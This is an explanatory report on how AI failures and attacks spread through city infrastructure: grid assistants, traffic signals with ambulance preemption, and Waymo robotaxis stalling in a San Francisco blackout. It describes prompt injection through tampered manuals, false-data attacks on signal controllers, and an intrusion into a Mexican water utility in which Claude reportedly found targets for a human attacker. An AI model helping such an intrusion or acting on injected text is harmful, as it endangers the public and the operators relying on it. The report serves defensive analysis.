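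Unlike older controllers, assistants based on language models receive both their instructions and the documents they read as text, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. An attacker can therefore hide a command in a manual or a web page, a technique called prompt injection. Staff who paste network diagrams or configuration files into public chatbots may unintentionally give outsiders the information they need to make a false document convincing.

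Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company that runs an electricity grid uses an AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support decisions. The assistant reads engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and advisories from suppliers. An attacker tampers with one of these sources or with an update to the model. When the grid is under strain, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. An operator facing many alarms accepts the recommendation because it appears to follow procedure. The action changes protection settings or assumptions about power generation, which puts more stress on neighbouring systems. Other tools then reuse the same false information, so staff take longer to find the cause.

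The scenario is invented and requires several things to go wrong in succession, including a mistake by the operator. But the operator is a weaker safeguard than the word "advisory" suggests, because people tend to rely too much on automated advice (automation bias). If the assistant could operate the switches itself, the attacker would face one fewer obstacle. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners therefore advise organisations not to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems.

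### Ransomware beneath the AI

An attacker can stop an AI system without touching its model by disabling the network it runs on. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them. City networks are frequent targets, and attacks on them can disrupt emergency services.

Saint Paul, the capital of Minnesota, suffered such an attack in July 2025 (no known AI role). The City of Saint Paul's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025) gives a day-by-day account:

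| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The city detects intruders using privileged accounts on a backup server |
| 28 July | The intruders try to encrypt servers, and the city shuts down its whole network |
| 29 July | The mayor declares an emergency and the governor activates the National Guard |
| 1 August | The city tests a backup that gives police and fire vehicles direct access to computer-aided dispatch |
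| 10–12 August | More than 3,000 employees reset their passwords in person and have their devices scanned |
| 11 August | The attackers publish some of the city's data after it refuses to pay |
| 14 August | The National Guard's cyber team leaves after 17 days |

Mayor Melvin Carter said in a City of Saint Paul statement that the citywide outages resulted directly from the protective shutdown. As at Colonial Pipeline, the defenders caused much of the disruption themselves. They may well have been right to shut systems down, since the city kept clean backups from 25 July and could rebuild without paying a ransom.

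The city says that it answered 911 calls without interruption and that police, fire and ambulance crews kept responding. But the vehicles had evidently lost their usual link to the dispatch software, because the city was still testing a replacement four days after the shutdown. Losing that link can slow the service without interrupting it, and officers who get an address by radio instead of on a screen take up more of a dispatcher's time, which raises the dispatch centre's utilisation.

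Early on 7 August 2026, malware infected the network of Suisun City, California, a town of 30,000 people. The city shut down its network and declared a state of emergency, according to KQED's *Suisun City Declares State of Emergency After Cyberattack*. The Record's *Local governments in four states dealing with cyberattacks that have shut down services* reports that the malware affected 911 call routing and police and fire dispatch, so the city sent its calls through the county's dispatch centre. In Dallas, a 2023 ransomware attack disrupted computer-aided dispatch, according to the email-security company Paubox. AI is not known to have played a role in either attack.

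Suisun City's fallback worked partly because the town is small. A centre that serves 400,000 people would receive about 7.5 per cent more calls if it took over those from a town of 30,000. If the larger centre failed and the town's dispatchers took its calls, they would handle more than fourteen times their usual number. Plans for neighbours to cover for each other therefore need to specify how much extra work each can absorb.

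In a shutdown like Saint Paul's, an AI controller could lose its data, its computer and its connection to street equipment at once. Backups would restore the software but not the measurements missed during the outage. A forecasting model would restart with days or weeks missing from its recent history, and might need closer supervision until the gap no longer affected its forecasts.

### Attackers who use AI

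Attackers also use AI, and in 2026 investigators published detailed evidence of its use against operational technology. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. The industrial-security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusion.

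Claude did much of the technical work, according to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*. After the attacker entered the utility's office network in January, Claude found a server that linked this network to the industrial systems and identified the server as a valuable target. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems. Attempts to log in to the server failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the operational technology. It also reports no disruption to the water supply. The nearest label for this case is "AI as carrier", because a person started the intrusion and AI extended it.

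Dragos concludes that AI gave the attacker no new methods against industrial equipment but cut work on attack tools from the usual days or weeks to hours. The company sells the kind of monitoring it recommends, but it also plays down talk of AI bringing down infrastructure by itself, which makes the finding more credible. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attacker breached several organisations by manual hacking, so AI was not essential everywhere in the campaign. The case is weaker evidence about attacks with current models, because one of the models involved was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and newer models are much more capable.

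In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens programmable logic controllers in the United States (*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). These small industrial computers run equipment such as pumps and valves. The main targets include energy and water, which other city services depend on. The agencies judge that the attackers are probably exploring these systems so they can disrupt them later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs in Critical Facilities*, a summary by George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, says the activity has mainly been reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks.

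The agencies mostly recommend conventional measures, none of them specific to AI: finding every controller, installing security updates, taking the devices off the public internet, restricting access and watching for unusual activity. The scripts exploit weaknesses that are already public, so AI mainly lets more people exploit them and gives operators less time to fix them.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that by the end of November the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. The incidents involved software that uses language models to automate stages of an attack. It too finds that the techniques are unchanged but are used faster and at larger scale. The size of the problem is unclear because a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies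 had been affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

A faster attack leaves a city less time to respond, even when the techniques are old. Saint Paul detected intruders three days before they tried to encrypt its servers, and used the time to check its backups and bring in specialists. A city facing a faster attacker might have to decide within hours whether to shut down its network, knowing less about which services the shutdown would interrupt.

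### How much research covers the spread of AI failures

Research on AI attacks says much more about how they begin than about how the damage spreads. For their review, Thapa and colleagues searched publications from January 2015 to January 2026, screened 250 records and kept 226. They divided the subject into five areas and drew up ten questions for each. They then recorded which sources had evidence on which of the 50 questions, and merged related questions into 21 categories. A source could count towards several areas:

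| Area | Sources |
|---|---|
| New capabilities for attackers and defenders | 157 |
| Routes into AI systems | 65 |
| People's control over AI systems | 40 |
| Organisations' capacity to respond | 35 |
| Propagation between systems | 23 |

Only about a tenth of the sources concern propagation, the area that matters most for cascades. Thapa and colleagues attribute the sparse evidence to the difficulty of observing such failures. They caution that the counts measure coverage in the literature, not how often incidents happen.

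The review sets out four mechanisms of propagation:

1. An error in one AI system disturbs systems that depend on it. A manipulated demand forecast, for example, leads to the wrong amount of generation, protective relays disconnect equipment, and other services lose power.
2. Automated decisions pass trouble on before people have time to intervene.
3. Many operators use the same model or supplier, so one compromise affects them all.
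4. AI-based protection amplifies a disturbance, either because an attacker has manipulated it or because neighbouring protective systems react to each other.

All four are plausible, but the review's support for them is mostly theoretical. It cites Rinaldi's 2001 article on interdependencies, a study of fault prediction in energy networks, a survey of AI agents, a threat model and a paper on military cyber agents. None of these reports a real incident. The review also overstates the difference in speed. It describes physical failures as spreading over hours, but the final stage of the 2003 North American blackout took less than five minutes, with no known AI involvement. Automation can shorten the early stages, when operators still have a chance to act, but some cascades were already too fast for people to respond to.

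The review's scope also partly explains the low count. Its search terms centred on recent AI such as language models and agents, and it included accidents only if they had some connection to security. It would probably have excluded a case where a broken camera caused a conventional signal controller to jam a hospital's access road. The 23 sources therefore can't show whether such cascades are rare or common.

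### Gartner's forecast for 2028

Gartner was much more definite, predicting in February 2026 that a misconfigured AI system will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its analyst Wam Voster suggested that the cause might be a well-meaning engineer, a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal, rather than hackers or a natural disaster.

CybersecAsia fairly objects that the forecast appeared in a press release without a full account of its method. The release gives no probability or past case, though it directs Gartner's clients to a longer report. It also does not define "shutdown", so people could disagree about whether a two-hour regional blackout had fulfilled the prediction.

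The article also reports critics' concern that such forecasts overstate the role of AI. They argue that an AI error rarely does great damage alone, because the damage also depends on unmonitored automation, accounts with more privileges than they need and poorly separated networks. A misplaced decimal can shut down conventional software too, but Gartner's Voster argues that AI makes matters worse because even developers cannot always predict how a small change in configuration will affect a complex model. This is a real difference from a controller with a few fixed rules, which engineers can check one by one. But it only explains why the model might produce a wrong command. Whether that command can disconnect a whole region depends on the permissions and limits around the model, as the critics argue.

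Gartner recommends providing an override that only authorised operators can use and testing changes on a detailed simulation of the system before installing them. An override would help only if the operators noticed the fault in time and had another way to run the service without the AI.

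## Traffic signals and priority for emergency vehicles

AI can choose which directions get the next green light at a junction. A conventional controller in a roadside cabinet usually still switches the lamps, and safety hardware in the same cabinet limits the harm a bad choice can do.

### How a junction chooses the next green

The detectors that count waiting vehicles are mostly video cameras or induction loops, which are wires buried in the road that respond to the metal in a vehicle. The cabinet controller organizes traffic into phases, each a group of movements that can safely run at the same time, such as all traffic going straight on along the north–south road. In its simplest mode it runs the phases on preset timings, and otherwise it adjusts the timings to the traffic detected. Every change of phase takes a few seconds of yellow and red, so frequent switching reduces the capacity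 of the intersection.

Max pressure, a rule that engineers adapted from radio networks, favours long queues that have somewhere to go. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, set out the calculation. Vehicles going from road l to road m get the weight

w(l,m) = x(l,m) − Σ r(m,p) x(m,p)

Here x(l,m) is the number of vehicles waiting to go from l to m, and r(m,p) is the share of vehicles on m that will continue to road p. The sum covers every road p that leads out of m, so it averages the queues ahead according to where drivers usually go. The controller multiplies each weight by c(l,m), the rate at which vehicles can leave on green, and adds up the results for each phase. The phase with the highest total, called its pressure, gets the green light.

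Suppose the north–south road can release 60 vehicles per minute of green in each direction, and the narrower east–west road can release 30. On the road to the south, 30 vehicles are waiting to go straight on and six to turn. Three-quarters of drivers go straight on, so the queue ahead counts as 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 6 = 24.

| Phase | Direction | Waiting | Queue ahead | Difference | Release rate | Pressure |
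|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North–south | Southbound | 26 | 24 | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| North–south | Northbound | 8 | 6 | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| East–west | Eastbound | 14 | 3 | 11 | 30 | 330 |
| East–west | Westbound | 9 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 150 |

East–west gets the green because its pressure is 480, compared with 240 for north–south, even though it has only 23 vehicles waiting and north–south has 34. An ambulance joining the southbound queue would count as one more vehicle and raise the north–south pressure to only 300, so east–west would still get the green. A broken sensor could reverse the decision. If the sensor on the road to the south reported no vehicles, the north–south pressure would jump to 1,680, and the signal would send more cars into a road that is already congested.

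Max pressure comes with a mathematical guarantee. Demand is feasible if some division of green time would keep utilisation below 1 for every movement. Whenever that is true, max pressure keeps the long-run average queue finite, without any forecast of demand. The proof follows |X|², the sum of the squares of all the queue lengths, and shows that its expected change in one time step is at most

k − ε|X|

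where k and ε are positive constants. Once the queues are long enough, this is negative and they tend to shrink.

The guarantee assumes that queues take up no space. On a real street, a queue can reach back through the previous junction and block it, which engineers call spillback. Some newer versions of the rule measure each queue as a share of the road's capacity, so a movement into a full road never gets a positive weight. The rule also requires the correct share of vehicles making each turn, and these shares change when drivers avoid an incident.

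In simulation, max pressure copes well with a disturbance. *PointQ model of an arterial network* (2015) modelled 270 extra vehicles an hour leaving a motorway for city streets. The average total queue was 75 vehicles under max pressure, compared with 200 under fixed timings, and the trip along the diversion took 475 seconds instead of 650. There is less evidence from the field, but Al Asif and colleagues cite a trial in which one variant cut travel time by 4 per cent compared with optimised fixed timings.

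In a decentralised system, each junction needs data only on its own queues and those of its neighbours, so a fault at one has few direct ways to spread to the rest. Al Asif and colleagues point out that one failure in a centralised system can disrupt coordination across a large part of the network.

### Learned controllers and where cities use them

A learned controller replaces the pressure formula with a neural network trained by trial and error in a simulator. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) built one for a simulated junction in Cologne. It receives the queue length and the first vehicle's wait in each of eight lanes, and picks one of eight phases every ten seconds. Vehicles waited 5.3 seconds on average with this controller, compared with 38.9 under fixed timings.

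Such a network can also learn to prepare for traffic that has not yet arrived. In the US Department of Transportation's summary *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026), a controller that accounted for upstream congestion cut total time spent by up to 19 per cent compared with the city's own signal plan. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) argues that researchers often compare learned controllers with fixed timings rather than with the adaptive systems already in use, which would be a harder test.

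Cities have begun to let AI control traffic signals directly, mostly on a small scale. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that 19 junctions in the Haidian district use a system that generates about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds and can extend a green light by 1 to 15 seconds. At 13 of them, speeds rose by about 21 per cent and a congestion index fell by about 19 per cent, but the article doesn't compare them with junctions that kept their old timings. USDOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that an AI controller cut time spent in traffic by about 30 per cent at one busy junction.

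Google's Green Light is more widespread, but it only recommends signal timings, based on a model of traffic built from Google Maps data. City engineers can install the new timings in as little as five minutes. It covered 18 cities by May 2025, including 114 junctions in Boston, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). Vancouver began a pilot in July 2026. Engineers reject some of the recommendations. heise online's *Traffic control* reports that Seattle reversed a change that brought no benefit, and that engineers in Manchester repeatedly ignored recommendations because they had set certain lights to favour buses. The software is designed to minimise stops and could not detect that buses had priority at those lights.

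A signal controller trained in simulation can lose much of its advantage on real streets. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in one simulated environment and ran them in a second that stood in for the real world. They changed one thing at a time, such as sensor noise, driver behaviour or the city's objective, and every kind of change made performance worse. The largest losses came from delays of 20 to 60 seconds between a decision and the change of lights. Failed detectors did less damage than detectors that covered only a short stretch of road. The researchers also tested 18 remedies. For problems other than delay and restricted phase changes, a remedy that helped on one road network could do harm on another, so a city can't assume that a fix tested elsewhere will work on its own streets.

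### How an ambulance gets a green light

Emergency vehicles usually rely on preemption, a rule that overrides the normal choice of phase. The vehicle sends a request as it approaches. The controller ends any conflicting green with the usual yellow and red, gives the vehicle's direction a green, holds it until the vehicle has passed and then returns to normal.

AI-controlled signals still need specific rules for emergency vehicles. *SignalClaw* (2026) compared controllers in simulated traffic that included emergency vehicles. Under max pressure control, the average delay for emergency vehicles was between 42 and 72 seconds, depending on the scenario. A learned controller trained only on normal traffic delayed them longer, by 78 and 95 seconds in two scenarios, because it could not distinguish an ambulance from a car. A controller with specific rules for emergencies cut the delay to between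 11 and 19 seconds.

Emergency vehicles can request a green light by sound, light, radio or satellite positioning, and USDOT (2025) lists cost, maintenance, bad weather and physical obstructions as common problems. Austin, Texas, long used transmitters on its vehicles and receivers on traffic poles, but had trouble with weather and upkeep. Its newer system connects to the computer in the ambulance and requests the green light well before the crew reaches the intersection, according to KXAN's *Austin First Responders to Get New Traffic-Signal System*. The early request gives the signal more time to clear the queue, but a fault in the ambulance's computer could leave the crew without green lights.

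Evaluations of signal priority report savings of one to two minutes per trip. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) cites an evaluation at six junctions in Denver that found response times fell by 14 to 23 per cent, or 70 seconds on average. The City of San José studied 451 fire-service trips along a 1.5-mile route with six equipped junctions. The average fell from 8 minutes 38 seconds to 6 minutes 51 seconds, or about 18 seconds saved per junction. This was a before-and-after comparison on one route, so changes in traffic may account for part of the gain. Applied Information, which sells such a system, says its customers' vehicles triggered 4.3 million green lights in 2024 and saved more than 13,000 hours (Arminas, 2025, *Better response as emergency vehicles take priority*), which is only about 11 seconds per green light.

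Preemption delays other traffic. FHWA puts the average preemption at 25 seconds and says that side streets usually recover within one signal cycle. But *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) cites research in which poorly coordinated preemption delayed cross traffic by 18 to 32 seconds per vehicle each time, and congestion spread through the network.

Spare capacity can explain much of the difference. Suppose a side street can release 18 cars per 90-second cycle, and a preemption takes away enough green time for ten of them. If 12 cars arrive per cycle, four are left over and the next green clears them. If 17 arrive, nine are left over, and clearing them takes nine more cycles, or 13.5 minutes. During a major incident, another fire engine may well come through in that time.

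Coverage is often limited to certain junctions or vehicles. San José's system excluded junctions owned by others, such as the county. In 2026, a city in Virginia introduced preemption for fire trucks but not ambulances, despite objections from ambulance officials (FireRescue1, *Va. city rolls out green-light technology for fire trucks, not ambulances*, 2026).

A city may come to depend on preemption where it works. Winnipeg's fire and paramedic service plans to reduce its stations from 30 to 24, and the City of Winnipeg's *Giving emergency vehicles the green light* says the plan depends on city-wide preemption. With fewer stations, crews would drive farther on average, so a failure of the signal system would delay them more than it would today.

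### What the conflict monitor prevents

A conflict monitor, or malfunction management unit, sits between the cabinet controller and the lamps. It is separate hardware, and physical wires on a circuit board set which phases may be green together. If two phases that are not wired together turn green at once, the monitor overrides the controller and forces the junction into its safe state, typically flashing red in every direction. It also intervenes if a yellow or red light is too short. *Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) found that an attacker who controlled the cabinet's software still could not produce conflicting greens without opening the cabinet.

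The same protection applies when AI controls the signals. If a faulty model ordered green lights in all directions, the monitor would switch them to flashing red. But the monitor only checks whether a combination of lights is safe at that moment. It does not measure queues, so it accepts timings that are legal but cause very long queues.

A controller could give a hospital's exit road seven seconds of green in every two-minute cycle, enough for about three cars. If eight arrive per cycle, the queue grows by five each time, or 150 an hour, without triggering the monitor. The monitor would also allow red lights in all directions, or greens at neighbouring junctions timed so that every group of cars has to stop again.

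The safe state also disrupts traffic, because flashing red makes every driver stop and take turns, which lowers the junction's capacity. Some driverless cars have had particular trouble at junctions without working signals. In the system that Ghena and colleagues examined, an attacker could trigger the safe state remotely, but a technician had to visit the cabinet to reset it. If an attacker did this at 100 junctions and the city had four technicians who each needed half an hour per junction, restoring them all would take 12.5 hours.

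### Experiments with attacks and false data

Ghena and colleagues tested their attack on real equipment, with the permission of a Michigan road agency that ran just under a hundred signals. The agency's radios sent unencrypted data, and its devices still had their factory passwords. From more than half a mile away, the researchers used a radio of the same make to join the network and reach a controller at another junction. They could change the lights at their test junction on command. The system did not use AI. The researchers warned that an attacker could turn lights red to slow emergency vehicles, but they did not test this or measure traffic delays.

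A real case of tampering, with no known AI role, had similarly limited effects. Gordon recounts on the trade site Intertraffic that two men who interfered with traffic signals caused days of congestion but no accidents, and that a court sentenced them to two years' probation in 2009.

An attacker can also send the controller false data without tampering with the controller itself. In the worked junction above, five non-existent cars in the southbound queue would raise the north–south pressure from 240 to 540 and give that direction the green light. Yen, Ghosal and Zhang (2018) studied attacks on this family of rules in *Falsified Data Attack on Backpressure-based Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*.

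In the best-known experiment of this kind, from the same year, Chen, Yin and colleagues attacked I-SIG in simulation (*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*). I-SIG is US government-sponsored software that plans signals from the positions and speeds that cars broadcast. It uses conventional optimisation, not a learned model, and had cut delay by 26.6 per cent at real junctions. In the attack, one car with valid credentials reported a false speed and position.

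By default, the software planned only two stages ahead because roadside computers were too slow for more, and its first priority was to serve every vehicle. A single car that claimed it would arrive very late could therefore extend a green light while everyone else waited. This raised total delay by up to 68.1 per cent. The software had cut delay to 73.4 per cent of its level without the software, so at that maximum, delay was about 23.4 per cent higher than if the software had not been used (0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234).

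Chen and colleagues also simulated a real junction, using an hour of traffic they had filmed there. They let the software plan five stages ahead and assumed that only some cars could broadcast, so it had to estimate where the others were. The attacker used false data to create queues of non-existent cars, which increased delay by between 133 and 193 per cent, even though every light remained legal throughout. Left-turning vehicles overflowed their lane and blocked the traffic going straight on. During the worst jam, 22 per cent of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute.

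Saleh and colleagues applied the idea to their learned controller in Cologne. The attacker could only add non-existent vehicles to the two lanes of one approach road, up to a fixed number per lane. The table shows the average wait in seconds across the simulated junction:

| What the attacker reports | Up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Up to 20 false vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing false | 5.3 | 5.3 |
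| Random numbers | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Numbers chosen with a trained imitation of the controller | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 |

An attacker who always reported the maximum needed no knowledge of the controller and did at least as much damage as the sophisticated attack. The controller gave the attacker's road too much green time, which delayed traffic on the other roads. With the imitation attack and ten false vehicles per lane, the average wait on the other three roads rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while it fell slightly on the attacker's road. An ambulance's delay would depend heavily on which road it was using.

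Even under the worst of these attacks, the average wait was shorter than the 38.9 seconds under fixed timings, so an operator who switched to the fixed plan in response would have made it longer. The fixed plan may have been a poor one, which is a reason for cities to keep their fallback timings up to date.

*Machine Learning for Cyber-Attack Identification from Traffic Flows* (2025) came closer to real equipment by running real hacking tools against virtual copies of signal controllers on an isolated network, connected to a traffic simulation of Daytona Beach, Florida. As a defence, *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues, proposes checking vehicles' reports against roadside sensors. Saleh and colleagues suggest rejecting reports of queues that grow faster than is physically possible, but have not yet tested the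 idea.

Neither Chen's nor Saleh's experiment measured the delay to ambulances. If an attack or fault only disabled preemption, the savings in Denver and San José suggest that ambulances would lose about one to two minutes on similar routes. The delay could be much longer in a jam like the one in Chen's simulation, which delayed some drivers by more than six minutes at a single junction. An ambulance with its siren on might get through faster than those drivers if others had room to pull aside, but a green light would help little if the road beyond it were full.

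## Robotaxi fleets that block streets in an emergency

When the software of a driverless taxi, or robotaxi, cannot find a safe way to proceed, the car stops and waits for remote assistance, which can obstruct the street. Remote assistance works well while only a few cars need it at a time, but on 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco led many cars run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to request help within a few hours. Some of them blocked ambulance and fire crews, in a case of "AI as carrier".

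### From a substation fire to a delayed ambulance

A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation caused the blackout. About 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city, lost electricity, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Many traffic signals went dark.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then takes a turn. Sometimes it also asks a remote assistant to confirm that crossing is safe, and the car waits for the answer. The company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistants give advice, which the software can reject, and do not steer the car.

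Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator of robotaxi services, give the fullest account of the day. Waymo (2026) submitted the first on 30 January, and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) followed on 13 February. SFMTA runs the city's public transport and manages its traffic, and it also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments.

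| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation, finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it to let other crews in |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own depots have lost power; 911 dispatchers start calling its hotline for emergency services |
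| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out for a call near Natoma Street and 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff ask the hotline to have that car moved |
| 5:36 pm | The first crew reaches a fire near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo car blocks another crew on its way there |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher calling about the car on Grant Avenue is still on hold |
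| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6–8 pm | Reports of robotaxis causing trouble reach their peak |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's filing does not record what happened to the patient or whether another crew could have gone instead.

A single car in the wrong place was enough to cause the obstruction at the substation, which happened more than two and a half hours before the backlog of requests formed, so the backlog can't have caused it. The same was true in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026, when a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting (AI as origin, since the obstruction began with the car).

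The obstruction at the substation also shows how failures in the power grid and on the streets could worsen each other. If the car had delayed the firefighters for long, it could have prolonged the blackout that was disrupting the rest of the fleet. Neither filing suggests that it did.

Dispatchers also lost time. Between about 3 and 8 pm, they called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. This was equivalent to losing one dispatcher for half of that period. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly, as he had also had to do in June 2025 after five hotline calls totaling 38 minutes brought no effective response.

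The dispatch centre was already very busy, with 3,978 emergency calls that day, about 40 per cent more than the average of 2,785. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with its usual 507, partly because people were stuck in lifts and the power cut had set off building alarms. SFMTA acknowledges that the large majority of the emergency calls had nothing to do with robotaxis.

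### How many cars stopped

Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars operated in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The city calculates that up to 64 stops may have ended only when someone came to move the car.

Some public accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says on its page about a hearing on 2 March 2026 that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives a similar figure. That figure is the number of stops. Only 829 cars were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

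Some of the stops happened away from dark signals. The regulator counts any stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says its total may include cars held up by ordinary congestion or other people's erratic driving, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed help. It also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been more than four successful crossings for each stop.

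Where the cars stopped and for how long matters more to an ambulance than how many stalled, and Waymo has kept those details confidential. At a meeting in January, the company admitted to a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles but declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the totals three weeks later. At the March hearing, it still would not say how long cars had blocked traffic.

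The city's count is much lower because it relies on people reporting a specific location. SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports of about a fifth of the 42 incidents mentioned emergency services, and a quarter of the incidents involved several robotaxis. In seven, a stopped Waymo blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, one of which was 41 minutes late.

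SFMTA concedes that its records "cannot provide a comprehensive view" of how the cars affected emergency services. Staff keep those records to run services rather than to study robotaxis, and on a busy night many incidents go unrecorded. The effects of the stopped cars are also hard to separate from those of the blackout, which would have jammed the streets anyway. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers moved a car themselves, while the city's records contain at least four.

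The three obstructed responses are much better evidence than any estimate of the citywide effect, because the city's records give a time, place and crew for each. The records do not show how much Waymo delayed the average ambulance, and the city has not claimed to know.

### A queue for remote assistance

The backlog can be understood as a queue. Waymo did not disclose how many assistants were working that evening, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose all 829 cars are on the road at once, 60 assistants are on duty and each request takes one minute to answer. A car stops when it sends a request and drives on when it gets an answer.

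If each moving car requests help every 20 minutes, the assistants can keep up. About 39 requests arrive per minute, and about 39 cars are stopped at any time, each for about a minute.

If each moving car requests help every ten minutes, the fleet would send up to 83 requests per minute. The assistants can answer only 60, so utilisation rises above 1 and a queue forms. But unlike the backlog in a hospital laboratory, this one does not grow for ever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It settles when the cars still moving send exactly 60 requests a minute. If T is the number of minutes between a moving car's requests, then

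cars moving = 60 × T

cars stopped = 829 − 60 × T

These formulas apply when T is below about 12.8 minutes, the point at which the assistants are fully occupied. The average length of a stop is the number of stopped cars divided by 60.

| Time between a moving car's requests | Requests answered per minute | Cars stopped at any time | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 39 | 39 | 1 minute |
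| 10 minutes | 60 | 229 | 3.8 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 60 | 529 | 8.8 minutes |

Cutting the interval from 20 minutes to ten makes almost six times as many cars stop. The regulator would also see a larger share of the stops, because hardly any would reach the two-minute threshold with a 20-minute interval, but most would with a ten-minute one.

The real backlog was probably milder than the ten-minute case. At 60 answers a minute, the cars in that case would make 1,593 stops in under half an hour, but the real fleet took eleven hours. One reason may be that the 829 cars were not all on the road together. But the illustration's 60 assistants may be too many for one city. They amount to one for every 14 cars, whereas in February 2026 Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43.

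Stopped cars can also generate more requests. A robotaxi stuck behind another may need help to get around it, and a car waiting in a junction blocks cross traffic, which makes the scene harder for other cars to interpret. Requests then come more often, so more cars stop.

Suppose the interval would be 12 minutes if stopped cars did not shorten it. The formula then gives 109 stopped cars. If every 100 stopped cars shorten the interval by half a minute, the number settles at about 156. If they shorten it by a full minute, it settles at about 270. If they shorten it by a minute and a half, the calculation gives 1,090, more than the whole fleet, so the jam would keep spreading until nearly every car had stopped.

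The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that pictures from the blackout show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If one car is holding up eight others, answering it first may free all nine, while starting with the other eight would take eight minutes of an assistant's time and free none. Smith speculates that the industry lacks good systems for ranking and reassigning requests, which could make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would. He also speculates that the blackout may have disrupted the wireless link, or that the cars may have rejected the advice they received.

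Suspending the service did not end the problems. In the ten-minute case, 60 assistants could clear 229 waiting cars in about four minutes if no new requests arrived. Yet reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. People may have reported problems late, but the cars also had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or parking place, and some could not move until a person arrived.

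### What Waymo changed

Waymo blamed the size of the blackout for most of the gridlock, but accepted that slow responses to its cars' requests had contributed. It said the confirmation checks had worked in smaller power cuts and that it was now adapting them to a larger fleet. Its cars now receive data showing which areas are blacked out, so they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. At the March hearing, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

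Reducing the number of requests is a sensible priority. In the illustration, if cars request help every five minutes, Waymo would need about 138 assistants to prevent a queue, more than twice the 60 on duty. If cars requested help every 13 minutes instead, those 60 would be enough.

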